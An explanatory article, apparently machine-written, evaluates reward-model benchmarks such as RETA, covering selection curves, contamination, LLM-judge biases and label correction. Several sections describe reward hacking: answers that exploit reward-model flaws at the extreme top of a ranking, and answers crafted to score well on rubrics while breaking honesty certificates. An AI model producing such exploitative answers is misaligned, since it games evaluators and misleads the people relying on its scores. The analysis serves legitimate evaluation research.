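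RETA at 1/4 is much steadier than best-of-256 but hardly steadier than best-of-10, which selects about as hard. RETA at 1/4 averages the labels of 64 of the 256 answers, which gives about an eighth of the random error of a single label, leaving aside differences between prompts. The best-of-10 estimate also spreads its weight over many answers, and its random error is about that of a plain average of 48 labels, only 15% more than for 64. Most of the gain in steadiness therefore comes from selecting less hard, which an evaluator can do with either measure.

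### Reading a RETA curve

Computing RETA for many values of η gives a curve. Chen and colleagues plot 15 points for each reward model, with η shrinking from left to right on a logarithmic scale. Every curve starts at 1 because at η = 1 the group contains all the answers. The table adds a second hypothetical reward model, which ranks the same eight answers so that their oracle scores appear in the order 4, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 3.

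| η | Answers in the group | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.73 |

The first model's curve rises all the way, so its top-ranked answer is the best one to use. The second model's curve peaks at η = 1/2 and ends below 1, so using its top-ranked answer is worse than picking one at random. Someone who has to use the second model should draw several answers, keep the higher-scoring half, and choose one of those at random. Chen and colleagues recommend reading the best cut-off from the curve in this way. In their main set, the curves of three of the ten models fell as η approached zero.

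The peak of a measured curve tends to be an overestimate, however, because it is the highest of 15 noisy points. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, guard against this in a related problem, choosing the largest safe n for best-of-n. They pick the limit using half of the data and check on the other half whether it helps. The same split would work for η. HedgeTune, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), also uses answers with known true quality to find the point at which harder selection stops helping.

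A curve that has begun to fall can recover, so an evaluator can't safely stop at the first decline. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would rule this out for best-of-n, in which the true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Gui and colleagues proved a weaker result, that the curve has no more turns than the oracle's average quality has along the reward model's ranking. The weaker result is the safer guide because it allows for more than one turn. Suppose answers ranked between the top 10% and the top 1% are good, those between the top 1% and the top 0.01% are bad, and those above are good again. Best-of-20 mostly finds good answers, best-of-1,000 mostly finds bad ones, and best-of-1,000,000 finds good ones again, so the curve turns twice.

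Evidence on how well cut-offs work in practice is also limited. Carey tried them in three simulated control tasks, training programs to imitate only the demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed objective. These programs did better on the true objective than ones that maximised the flawed one. Compared with a program that imitated all the demonstrations, however, they did clearly better in only one task, with a cut-off at the top 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two.

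### Dividing by the average

The denominator, which Chen and colleagues call the normaliser, is meant to stop easy or hard prompts from distorting the result. To test it, they computed the average perplexity of the answers to each prompt and fitted smooth curves of RETA against it, with and without the normaliser. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The curves were flatter with the normaliser than without it. Without it, they fell as perplexity rose, meaning that the selected answers scored lower on prompts with less predictable answers.

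This is a comparison of plots by eye, and part of the result follows from the normalisation itself. If the oracle gives low scores to everything on a hard prompt, dividing by the prompt's average removes most of the effect, as would subtracting it. The correction isn't needed to rank reward models on one shared pool, since they all face the same prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average would change every model's result by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

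Division assumes that the oracle's scale has a true zero, so shifting the scale changes RETA. If the oracle had added 10 to every score in the example, the order of the answers and the distances between them would be the same, but RETA would be 17/15.5, or 1.10, instead of 1.27. Scoring from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10 would give 6/4.5, or 1.33. The reward model is the same in every case. RETA values are therefore not comparable between benchmarks whose oracles use different scales, and 1.27 does not mean "27% better".

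Adding a constant to every score can reverse a RETA ranking. For example, the answers to one prompt might average 2 and the answers to another 8. Reward model A's top group averages 3 on the first prompt and 8 on the second, while reward model B's averages 2 and 10. B selects better answers overall, averaging 6 to A's 5.5. But A scores higher on RETA, 1.25 to 1.13, because a one-point gain counts four times as much on the prompt with the lower average. Adding 10 to every score puts B ahead, 1.06 to 1.04.

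One remedy is to subtract the average instead of dividing by it, as Gui and colleagues do in a measure they call tail excess. In the first example, tail excess is 7 − 5.5 = 1.5, and it stays at 1.5 after adding 10. It still depends on the oracle's units, but it is easy to interpret when the oracle only records whether an answer is correct. An excess of 0.05 then means that the top group is correct five percentage points more often than average. Another option is to report the share of the possible gain that a model achieves. The first reward model gains 1.5 points over the average and a perfect ranking would gain 2, so its share is 75%. For a single prompt, neither a shift nor a change of units affects this figure. The published results allow a rough estimate of this share. In the main set, ranking by the oracle's own scores gives a RETA of only 1.184 at η = 1/4, so a reward model at 1.06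 achieves about a third of the possible gain.

### Agreement with win rates

Chen and colleagues also checked RETA against a second measure of quality. For each reward model, they took the 64 answers it ranked highest for each prompt and had GPT-4 judge whether each one or GPT-4's own answer was better. They say the results align well with RETA at 1/4. The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from their published scores, is 0.90.

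The two measures are very similar, though, because they cover the same quarter of the answers and both use GPT-4 as the judge. If GPT-4 rates long answers too highly, for example, a reward model with the same bias will do well on both. Chen and colleagues point out that the win rate is a variant of RETA with different labels, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and conclude that RETA is somewhat robust to how the oracle assigns its labels. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it does little to show whether people would prefer the selected answers. The variant works only without the normaliser, since the average of these labels can be zero or negative.

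Chen and colleagues also report a hit rate, the share of the oracle's best 64 answers that appear among the reward model's top 64. Its rank correlation with the win rate is 0.90, the same as RETA's. They criticise the hit rate for separating the models less clearly and for ignoring the order within the oracle's best 64. Unlike RETA, however, it uses only the oracle's ranking, so adding 10 to every oracle score would not change it. NDCG has a lower correlation, at 0.68, but it uses one answer per prompt while the win rate covers 64.

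### The extreme top

The most serious objection is that averaging over a wide group can hide bad answers at the very top. Suppose the top 1% of a reward model's ranking consists of answers that exploit a flaw and average only 3 from the oracle, while the rest of the top quarter averages 7 and all answers together average 5.5. RETA at 1/4 stays steady, at 1.24 instead of the 1.27 it would be without the flaw, because the exploiting answers make up only 1 in 25 of the top quarter. But best-of-256 picks one of them in 92% of cases, so the answers it returns average 3.3, well below a random pick.

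Training can shift a model's answers even further towards the top scores. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed an idealised model trained with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. They assumed that true quality and the reward model's scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the probability of an answer with score u by an amount proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. By their formulas, a model that has moved 2 nats from its starting point writes answers from the original top 10% about 87% of the time and from the top 1% about 18% of the time. At 10 nats, more than 99% of its answers come from the top 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues found that when a reward model has errors in the top region, performance looks acceptable at first but collapses as training continues. They also found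 that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly, and misjudges everything else, gives results close to the best possible at moderate distances. This is a good reason to prefer RETA to accuracy over all pairs, and a reason to choose a small η and care about the order within the group.

Whether the highest-scoring answers are good or bad depends on how often the reward model makes huge errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true quality plus an independent error and study how average quality above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, which is what a RETA curve shows as η shrinks. If very large errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" error), an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error, so average quality falls back to that of a random answer and RETA returns to 1. With sufficiently light-tailed errors,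 quality keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues found the scores of two open reward models broadly consistent with light tails. One was Starling-7B, which Chen and colleagues also tested. The independence assumption is doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, light-tailed errors that violated it by being larger for bad answers pushed best-of-n below random selection. In one failing case, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

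Failures of this kind seem to be uncommon in ordinary use. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, using public answers collected by Frick and colleagues, and found only a few failures at the top, all in code generation. Frick and colleagues had already seen many reward models overoptimise on one of the same programming tests. The pools held only 32 answers per prompt, too few to reveal a flaw confined to the top 1%. Gui and colleagues produced such a flaw by hiding the questions from a reward model as it scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Its top 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average. Accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and had dropped by six points at best-of-256. With the questions visible, they found no clear decline. Their measure of the top region predicted where a limit on n would help only about as well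 as ranking accuracy, a simpler measure, did.

An evaluator can compute RETA at a smaller η from the same pool, but the result is less steady because it depends on fewer answers. At η = 1/64, only four of the 256 answers remain for each prompt, and at η = 1/256, RETA is the best-of-256 score divided by the average. Chen and colleagues note that their curves become noisier as η gets smaller. The top quarter of the current pool contains 64 answers per prompt. To have 64 in the top 1%, a pool would need 6,400 answers per prompt, and labelling 100 prompts at the price they paid would cost about $5,000 instead of $199.

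## What did the RETA benchmark find about ten reward models?

Chen and colleagues ran ten reward models on their main pool. The best achieved only about a third of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. The model with the highest score on an ordinary accuracy test ranked second to last.

### The ten models

Five of the ten were public models, which Chen and colleagues picked from the higher ranks of RewardBench. They considered only models with up to seven billion parameters that could score an answer without comparing it to another. The size limit excluded some strong candidates. When Ai2 launched RewardBench, Starling-7B was among the top five, but a related model with 34 billion parameters ranked first.

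Starling-7B dates from November 2023. Zhu, Frick and colleagues built it from Llama 2 7B Chat and trained it on GPT-4's preferences, as they describe in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*. Ziya-7B handles both Chinese and English. IDEA-CCNL trained it on 40,190 comparisons that the group labelled itself and 3,600 from public collections, according to *Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward*.

The other three public models are smaller. Deberta-0.3B has less than a twentieth of Starling's parameters. Its repository, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), dates from February 2023 and lists four training sets, including Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. Pythia-1.4B followed in April as OpenAssistant's *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023). RAFT-3B is specialised for the helpfulness part of Anthropic's collection, the source of the benchmark's prompts.

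Chen and colleagues trained the remaining five. They made three of these, RMv1, RMv2 and RMv3, by training Llama 2 7B on about 43,000 human comparisons from Anthropic-Helpful, varying the learning rate and other settings. The fourth has five output layers, or heads, and the fifth is an ensemble of RMv1, RMv2 and RMv3.

The paper's abstract describes results for publicly available and "proprietary" reward models. "Proprietary" appears to mean the five in-house models, since the study includes no other private ones. Chen and colleagues did not test any commercial laboratory's reward model. They built their own five from a public base model and public preference data, using a fairly standard training recipe, so the results don't show how the internal reward models of OpenAI or Anthropic would perform.

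### A third of the possible gain

The table orders the models by RETA at η = 1/4. Test accuracy is how often the model agreed with people's choices on the Anthropic-Helpful test pairs. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred an answer from the model's top quarter to its own answer. The share of the possible gain is roughly calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Test accuracy | RETA at 1/4 | Share of possible gain | Win rate |
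|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's own ranking | – | 1.1840 | 100% | 52.93% |
| Starling-7B | 70.64% | 1.0626 | 34% | 32.88% |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.68% | 1.0608 | 33% | 30.61% |
| RMv1 | 74.95% | 1.0567 | 31% | 30.78% |
| Five-headed model | 74.32% | 1.0563 | 31% | 29.95% |
| Ensemble | 74.84% | 1.0555 | 30% | 30.51% |
| RMv3 | 71.46% | 1.0545 | 30% | 30.01% |
| RMv2 | 74.69% | 1.0541 | 29% | 30.45% |
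| Ziya-7B | 65.72% | 1.0390 | 21% | 27.64% |
| RAFT-3B | 83.34% | 1.0363 | 20% | 27.26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.21% | 1.0322 | 18% | 27.09% |

If the answers to a prompt average 7 out of 10, Starling's RETA means that the quarter of them Starling ranks highest would average about 7.4, compared with 8.3 for perfect selection.

The top seven models are close together. Less than 5% of the possible gain separates Starling from RMv2, and the drop from RMv2 to Ziya is nearly twice as large. Chen and colleagues give no error margins in their table, so much of the order among the top seven may be due to chance.

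Starling also had an advantage because it was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo was the oracle. Zhu and colleagues warn that Starling probably shares GPT-4's biases, including those toward longer answers and certain formats. On the human-labelled test pairs, it ranked only eighth. Its base model, Llama 2 7B Chat, was also the reference policy that generated the answers, though it is unclear whether this helped.

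Deberta-0.3B did well for its size, but only when choosing a large group of answers. It beat Starling at η above about 1/3, but its RETA curve fell as η approached zero, and its first choices ranked eighth of ten by NDCG. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a small model cannot distinguish between the best answers. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the curves of Ziya-7B and the five-headed model also fell. Deberta's training data may have contributed too. OpenAssistant's developers report in *Reward model trained from human feedback* that the model was 99.88% accurate on one of the training sets, which consists of synthetic answers, and they suspect that some surface pattern reveals the better answer. A reward model that learned such a pattern could overrate any answer that contains it.

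IDEA-CCNL says that Ziya-7B is good at spotting repetition, truncated text and ignored instructions, but less accurate on answers of similar quality. This fits the model's low score, since a pool of 256 answers by one competent chatbot contains few of those flaws and many answers of similar quality.

### The case of RAFT-3B

RAFT-3B agreed with people on 83.34% of the test pairs, more than eight points ahead of the next model. Chen and colleagues suspected contamination, meaning the model had seen test data during training.

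The developers' own account supports them. In *Reward model for HH-RLHF*, they say they trained the model on 112,000 training pairs and the first 6,275 pairs of the test set. They evaluated it on the remaining 6,226 test pairs, where it scored 75.48%. Before this training, they had trained the base model for two epochs on the preferred answers from the same 112,000 training pairs and 6,275 test pairs.

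If half of the pairs in Chen and colleagues' test were among the 6,275, an accuracy of 91% on those and 75% on the others would produce the 83% they measured. The overlap is unknown because they used a smaller part of Anthropic's collection than the developers did.

Contamination explains RAFT-3B's high accuracy better than it explains its low RETA. On pairs held out from its training, RAFT-3B scored about as well as the best in-house models did in Chen and colleagues' test. RAFT-3B's developers caution that Anthropic's collection may contain leaks between training and test data, so even this 75% score could be a little high. Yet the in-house models achieved about 30% of the possible gain and RAFT-3B only 20%, so something other than an inflated test score must have made its choices worse.

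The length limit on RAFT-3B's training examples may be one reason. Its developers discarded every example of more than 512 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues set limits of 1,024 or 2,048 for their models, so RAFT-3B was trained less on long conversations and answers. It also started from a smaller base model, OpenLLaMA 3B, and may have had less exposure to the style of Llama 2 7B Chat than models built on Llama 2.

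An inability to handle new data in general seems a less likely cause. The developers retrained the model with the same settings and tested it on two other preference datasets. It scored 69.4% on one and 64.2% on the other, compared with 69.5% and 62.7% for reward models trained on those datasets. Retraining RAFT-3B without the 6,275 test pairs, and then with the longer examples restored, would help separate the possible causes.

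### Whose labels, and which answers?

One case shows that a model with high test accuracy can select poorly, but not how often this happens. The next table gives the rank correlation of four measures with the win rate across all ten models, calculated from the published scores. The second and third measures are both pairwise accuracy on new answers, one using every pair in the labelled pool and the other using two answers to each of many training prompts.

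| Measure | Source of the labels | Rank correlation with win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on existing test pairs | People | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on all pairs in the pool | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on new pairs for training prompts | GPT-4 | 0.94 |
| RETA at 1/4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 |

From results like the first row, Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy benchmarks alone cannot establish reliability. However, that row differs from RETA not only in the formula but also in who supplied the labels (people instead of GPT-4) and what wrote the answers (earlier assistants instead of Llama 2). In the third row, a GPT-4 oracle judged answers by a Llama model, and plain accuracy predicted the win rate at least as well as RETA did. The problem with the first row is therefore probably due more to its labels and answers than to its use of plain accuracy. The change of judge seems the most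 likely reason that Starling moves from eighth to first.

Chen and colleagues accept that the third measure works but object to its cost, which was about $335, or 1.68 times that of the pool. It cost this much because they labelled every pair. A random sample of 5,000 pairs would need 10,000 labels, costing about $78 at the pool's price, and would measure an accuracy near 70% with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The ten models scored between 60.8% and 77.7% on this measure, so the sample could have separated the strong models from the weak. Other evaluators could reuse these labels too, although the labels would not yield a RETA curve.

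In the second row, RAFT-3B and Pythia-1.4B have accuracies of 42.8% and 42.5% over all pairs in the pool, worse than guessing. Yet each placed about 36% of the oracle's best 64 answers in its own top 64, where guessing would place 25%, and both have a RETA above 1. It is hard to see how a model could order most pairs wrongly and still choose better than chance. A possible explanation is that some pairs combined answers to different prompts, which the paper's description does not rule out. A reward model that generally scores some prompts higher than others would then lose accuracy without choosing any worse within a prompt.

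Ten models are too few to show which measure is best. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a rank correlation of 0.21 runs from −0.5 to 0.75, and for 0.90 it runs from 0.6 to 0.98. Even these intervals are too narrow because the ten models aren't independent. The five in-house models share a base model and training data, and one of them combines three others. The low correlation in the first row is mostly due to two models. Leaving out RAFT-3B raises it from 0.21 to 0.52, and leaving out Starling as well raises it to 0.81.

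Of the ten models, Starling ranks first and the same three rank last on both RETA and the win rate. Among the six in between, the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.54, so a small difference in RETA scores gives a developer little reason to choose one model over another.

### Ensembles and extra heads

An ensemble might resist overoptimisation because when one member scores an answer too highly, the others may not. Chen and colleagues found that their ensemble stayed close to its best member across the RETA curve, and they suggest that combining three equally good models could improve reliability further.

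Ensembling has a very small effect at η = 1/4. The three members average 1.0551 and the ensemble scores 1.0555, which is below RMv1 on its own and takes three times the computing. When single answers are judged by NDCG, the ensemble's first choices are better than those of any member (0.269 against 0.265 for the best member), but its second choices are worse than those of all three. The members share a base model and training data, so they probably share many of their errors, and averaging cannot remove an error that all three make.

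The five-headed model applies the same idea with less compute, using one network instead of three. To make the heads differ, Chen and colleagues updated only two of the five, chosen at random, at each training step. Its other settings match those of RMv3, which has a single head. The five-headed model had a higher RETA than RMv3 at η of 1/32 and above, and a lower one at smaller η, where Chen and colleagues suspect reward hacking. At η of 1/4, the two differ by 0.0018. RMv1 and RMv2, which both have one head, differ by 0.0026, so ordinary variation between training runs could easily account for the smaller difference. Attributing any difference to the extra heads would require several runs of each design.

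### Longer conversations

The ranking changed on the second test set, which had 20 two-question exercises from MT-bench. Starling-7B again came first, but Ziya-7B rose from eighth place to second. Several models did no better than random selection, and some did worse. Neither the ensemble nor the extra heads improved reliability here.

Chen and colleagues conclude that this set is harder. It covers skills such as reasoning and mathematics, which everyday help requests test less directly, and the reward model must judge a whole conversation instead of one reply. Ziya's rise is less surprising because the model had shown competence on MT-bench in earlier tests, which is partly why Chen and colleagues included it.

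The results are also less certain than those from the main set because they come from a fifth as many prompts. If prompts in the two sets varied equally, standard errors would be about 2.2 times as large. A model slightly below the random baseline may therefore be no worse than random. Still, a move from eighth to second is a strong reason not to choose a reward model by its score on a different kind of task.

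### Evidence from newer models

These results cover reward models built on 2023 technology, and RAFT-3B's developers now recommend a newer model instead. No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with current reward models, and the missing benchmark files would make doing so harder.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) also tested one of the ten, Deberta-0.3B, in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They compared it with nine other reward models, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the oracle. They reduced labelling differently from RETA, by selecting the ten pairs of answers on which each two reward models' scores disagreed most. The oracle judged only those 450 pairs. Deberta came eighth, agreeing with the oracle 36.7% of the time. Two much newer models from the Skywork-V2 series came below it, at 26.0% and 24.9%, and the lower-scoring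 one had ranked far higher on RewardBench 2.

That weakly supports the impression that a small, old reward model can compete with larger ones. The ten agreement rates average 50%, as expected when two models take opposite sides on nearly every pair. Deberta's 36.7% therefore reflects how it did against these particular models and is little evidence of its accuracy on ordinary answers. Luo and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. A single extreme score compresses a model's other scores, which affects the choice of pairs.

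The gap between accuracy and selection also appears in newer models, with a different cause. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) use a measure much like RETA's numerator, the average quality of the answers that a reward model scores highest. But they rank the answers to all prompts in a single list, as a developer would when filtering training data, and keep the top 30%. Six open reward models selected answers with average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would have scored 2.83 and perfect selection 3.73, so the models achieved between 41% and 56% of the possible gain. These percentages are higher than Starling's 34%, but they aren't directly comparable because the prompts, answers and judges all differ.

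Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained two otherwise matching versions of a small reward model. One learned to match the average rating of each prompt's answers, and the other learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The second was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected from the single list had an average rating 0.12 points lower. Its training did not prevent it from scoring all the answers to one prompt too high and all those to another too low. RETA cannot detect this fault because it ranks the answers to each prompt separately.

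## Can the oracle be trusted, and how many human labels does it take to check it?

The comparison of ten reward models relies on GPT-4 Turbo's scores. If people would have scored the same answers differently, a reward model could come first just because its scores agree with GPT-4 Turbo's. Having people score a small random sample can provide much of the evidence that having them score the whole pool would.

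### Errors that averaging removes, and errors that it keeps

An oracle makes both random and systematic errors. Random error changes from one reading to the next, as when GPT-4 Turbo gives the same answer a 7 and then an 8. Systematic error recurs, as when a judge always adds a point for length. Chen and colleagues averaged ten scores per answer, which divides the random error by √10, or about 3.2. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, so the extra point for length remains in the average.

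Averaging ten scores per answer matters less for RETA than for NDCG or the right-hand end of a best-of-n curve, which depend on a single label per prompt. At η = 1/4, RETA covers 64 answers to each of 100 prompts, so even one score per answer would leave a random error of only 1/√6,400, or 0.0125 points.

The order in which a judge reads answers can also cause errors that repeated scoring will not reveal. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, the judges kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped. They chose the first answer in both orders 15.0% of the time, and the second answer in both orders 4.2% of the time. The RETA oracle always read the reference answer before the answer it was scoring, so any effect of that order is present in all ten scores.

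A systematic error does the most damage when a reward model has the same one. In this example, the oracle adds 3 points to long answers:

| Answer | Length | People's score | Oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | 8 | 8 |
| B | Short | 7 | 7 |
| C | Long | 6 | 9 |
| D | Long | 5 | 8 |

Reward model P ranks A and B highest. Reward model Q also overrates length, and ranks C and D highest. With people's scores, RETA at η = 1/2 is 1.15 for P and 0.85 for Q. With the oracle's scores, it is 0.94 for P and 1.06 for Q, so Q scores higher even though it is the worse model by people's scores.

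Much smaller biases can reverse a close ranking. If the oracle adds b points to long answers, and the share of long answers in Q's top group exceeds the share in P's by d, Q gains b × d points on P. Starling-7B led Deberta-0.3B by 0.0018 in RETA, or about 0.013 points if the answers average 7 out of 10. A bonus of 0.1 points would account for that lead if the share of long answers in Starling's top quarter were 13 percentage points higher than in Deberta's. Starling's lead over Ziya-7B was about 0.165 points, which would require a larger bias, for example a bonus of half a point and a difference of 33 percentage points.

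### Judges and their relatives

LLM judges often favour text from their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. This bias does not always extend to other models from the same company. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of GPT-4-0613, an older OpenAI model, by 7.0.

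Llama 2 7B Chat wrote every answer in the RETA pool, so GPT-4 Turbo could not have favoured its own answers there. In the win-rate check, however, GPT-4 compared each selected answer with one that GPT-4 had written. Any self-preference would have lowered the win rates of all ten reward models, but would not necessarily have changed their order.

A judge can also favour a model trained on the output of a model related to the judge, a bias called preference leakage. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two public sets of questions.

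To measure the bias for a pair of judges i and j, Li and colleagues used

$$\mathrm{PLS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right),$$

where $W_{ii}$ is the win rate that judge i gives its own student and $A_i$ is that student's average win rate under the two judges. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student 60% of the time and Gemini picks its own 55% of the time. GPT-4o's student then wins 60% under one judge and 45% under the other, an average of 52.5%, so its own judge's figure is 14.3% above average. For Gemini's student the excess is 15.8%, and the score is the mean of the two, 15.0%.

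With Mistral-7B as the student, GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%. If both judges were equally biased, each would pick its own student about 62% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%, which shows only that these two judges agreed, since both could be overrating the same student.

The bias shrank as the relationship between the judge and the source of the training data became more distant:

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
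|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had learned recognisable styles. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

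Paraphrasing did not help in a second experiment, where Li and colleagues used human verdicts as the standard. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student's answer than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 percentage points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

### Did Starling have a home advantage?

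Zhu and colleagues trained Starling-7B on Nectar, which they describe in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* as a "GPT-4 labeled ranking dataset". The oracle, GPT-4 Turbo, belongs to the same series as GPT-4.

Li and colleagues' results do not show how large Starling's advantage was, because their students were language models and Starling is a reward model. Leakage fell to 5.2% when a student learned from the large model's choices between pairs of answers instead of from its texts. I expect a larger effect for Starling, because a reward model reproduces those preferences directly, while a language model has to turn them into writing before a judge can reward them. RETA measures how well the reward model's preferences match the oracle's.

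Starling's eighth place on human-labelled pairs is uncertain evidence of such an effect, because all seven models above it had trained on human comparisons from Anthropic's collection, the source of the test pairs. The human labels probably inflate those models' scores, as the GPT-4 labels probably inflate Starling's. New human scores for answers in the pool would be a fairer test, since none of the ten models has trained on them.

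### Three oracles, one set of answers

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested how much a result depends on the choice of oracle. Its tasks push a model towards a conclusion the supplied documents do not support. One task requires a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents contain no prevention trials. An honest answer has to explain that no such figure follows from the evidence. For each task, the researchers wrote a certificate listing the claims an answer may and may not make.

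A language model writes a rubric for the task, and a second model writes an answer designed to score well on it. The rubric counts as exploited if the answer scores at least as high as an honest one and the oracle finds that the answer breaks the certificate. In the ivermectin example, an answer of "0.0%" scored 100 under one rubric, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues then froze 45 rubrics, the answers designed to exploit them and all the rubric scores, and changed only the oracle:

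| Oracle | Rubrics exploited | Honest answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

The failure rate for the same texts was 33% or 76%, depending on the oracle. The other two oracles confirmed all 15 of Claude's findings, so Claude may just have been more lenient. But all three relied on the same certificates, and an audit found that some of the supposedly honest reference answers left out things the certificates required. The experiment therefore can't show which oracle was right. In an earlier check, people agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 38 of 40 cases, but that check didn't show how much changing the oracle would affect the results.

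All 45 rubrics came from one model, so the experiment does not show whether a new oracle would also change a ranking. An oracle that is equally strict with every reward model changes the scores but may leave their order unchanged. A second oracle is a cheap test for a labelled pool. If it reverses the order of two reward models, the original order is in doubt, but agreement does not confirm the order, because both oracles may be making the same mistake. *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges on computer tasks, found that every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success.

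### People, language models and programs

Human labels are the natural way to check an LLM judge, but they are expensive. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes a search engine test for which experts spent two hours producing 100 labels. At that pace, scoring the 25,600 answers in the RETA pool would take 512 hours. Even at $30 an hour, that would cost about $15,000, compared with the $199 that Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4 Turbo's labels.

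| Oracle | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About a minute per label for search results, longer for long answers | Almost any task, but some need experts | Personal taste, fatigue, gaps in knowledge |
| LLM judge | Under a cent per answer in the RETA pool | Almost any written answer | Favours related models or the answer shown first |
| Checking program | Very little once someone has written the checks | Only tasks with a result that a program can verify | Accepts lucky guesses and misses faults that the checks don't cover |

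A checking program is usually the best choice where one exists, because its errors do not depend on who wrote the answer. It is of little use for the everyday requests in the RETA pool, such as requests for advice, because they have no single correct answer.

Human labels are imperfect too. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats them as a noisy target because they carry the biases of the people who wrote them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that a high rate of agreement with people can also hide a particular bias. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time might choose at random in the remaining cases, or it might always choose the longer answer in them. The second judge is far worse for a comparison of reward models, so a check of the oracle should look at the direction of its errors as well as their number.

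### Correcting cheap labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a large set of cheap labels with a small set of human ones. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The evaluator averages the cheap labels over the whole pool, then adds the average gap between human and cheap labels on a small random sample:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}(y_j-f_j).$$

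Here $f_i$ is the oracle's score for answer i, $y_j$ is a person's score for answer j, N is the number of answers in the pool, and S is the random sample of n answers. The result is right on average however biased the oracle is, because the second term measures and removes the bias.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how people would rate a reward model's top quarter in the RETA pool, which contains 6,400 answers. The oracle gives them an average score of 7.4. People score a random 100 of these answers and give them an average of 6.9. The oracle's average for the same 100 is 7.5, so the gap is −0.6 and the corrected estimate is 7.4 − 0.6 = 6.8.

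The human scores alone would also have given 6.9, but less precisely. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 100 has a standard error of 1.5/√100, or 0.15. The gaps between human and oracle scores vary less than that if the oracle tends to give high scores to the same answers as people do. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.9, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.09. Reaching that precision with human scores alone would take 278 labels, 178 more than with the oracle.

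The method saves labels when the gaps between human and oracle scores vary less than the human scores themselves. A constant bias doesn't matter, since an oracle that is always 2 points too generous has gaps that don't vary at all. If the pool is itself a sample and the evaluator wants a result for all possible answers, there is a further term for the pool's own sampling error. The exact condition is then

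$$\mathrm{Var}(y-f)+\frac{n}{N}\mathrm{Var}(f)<\mathrm{Var}(y).$$

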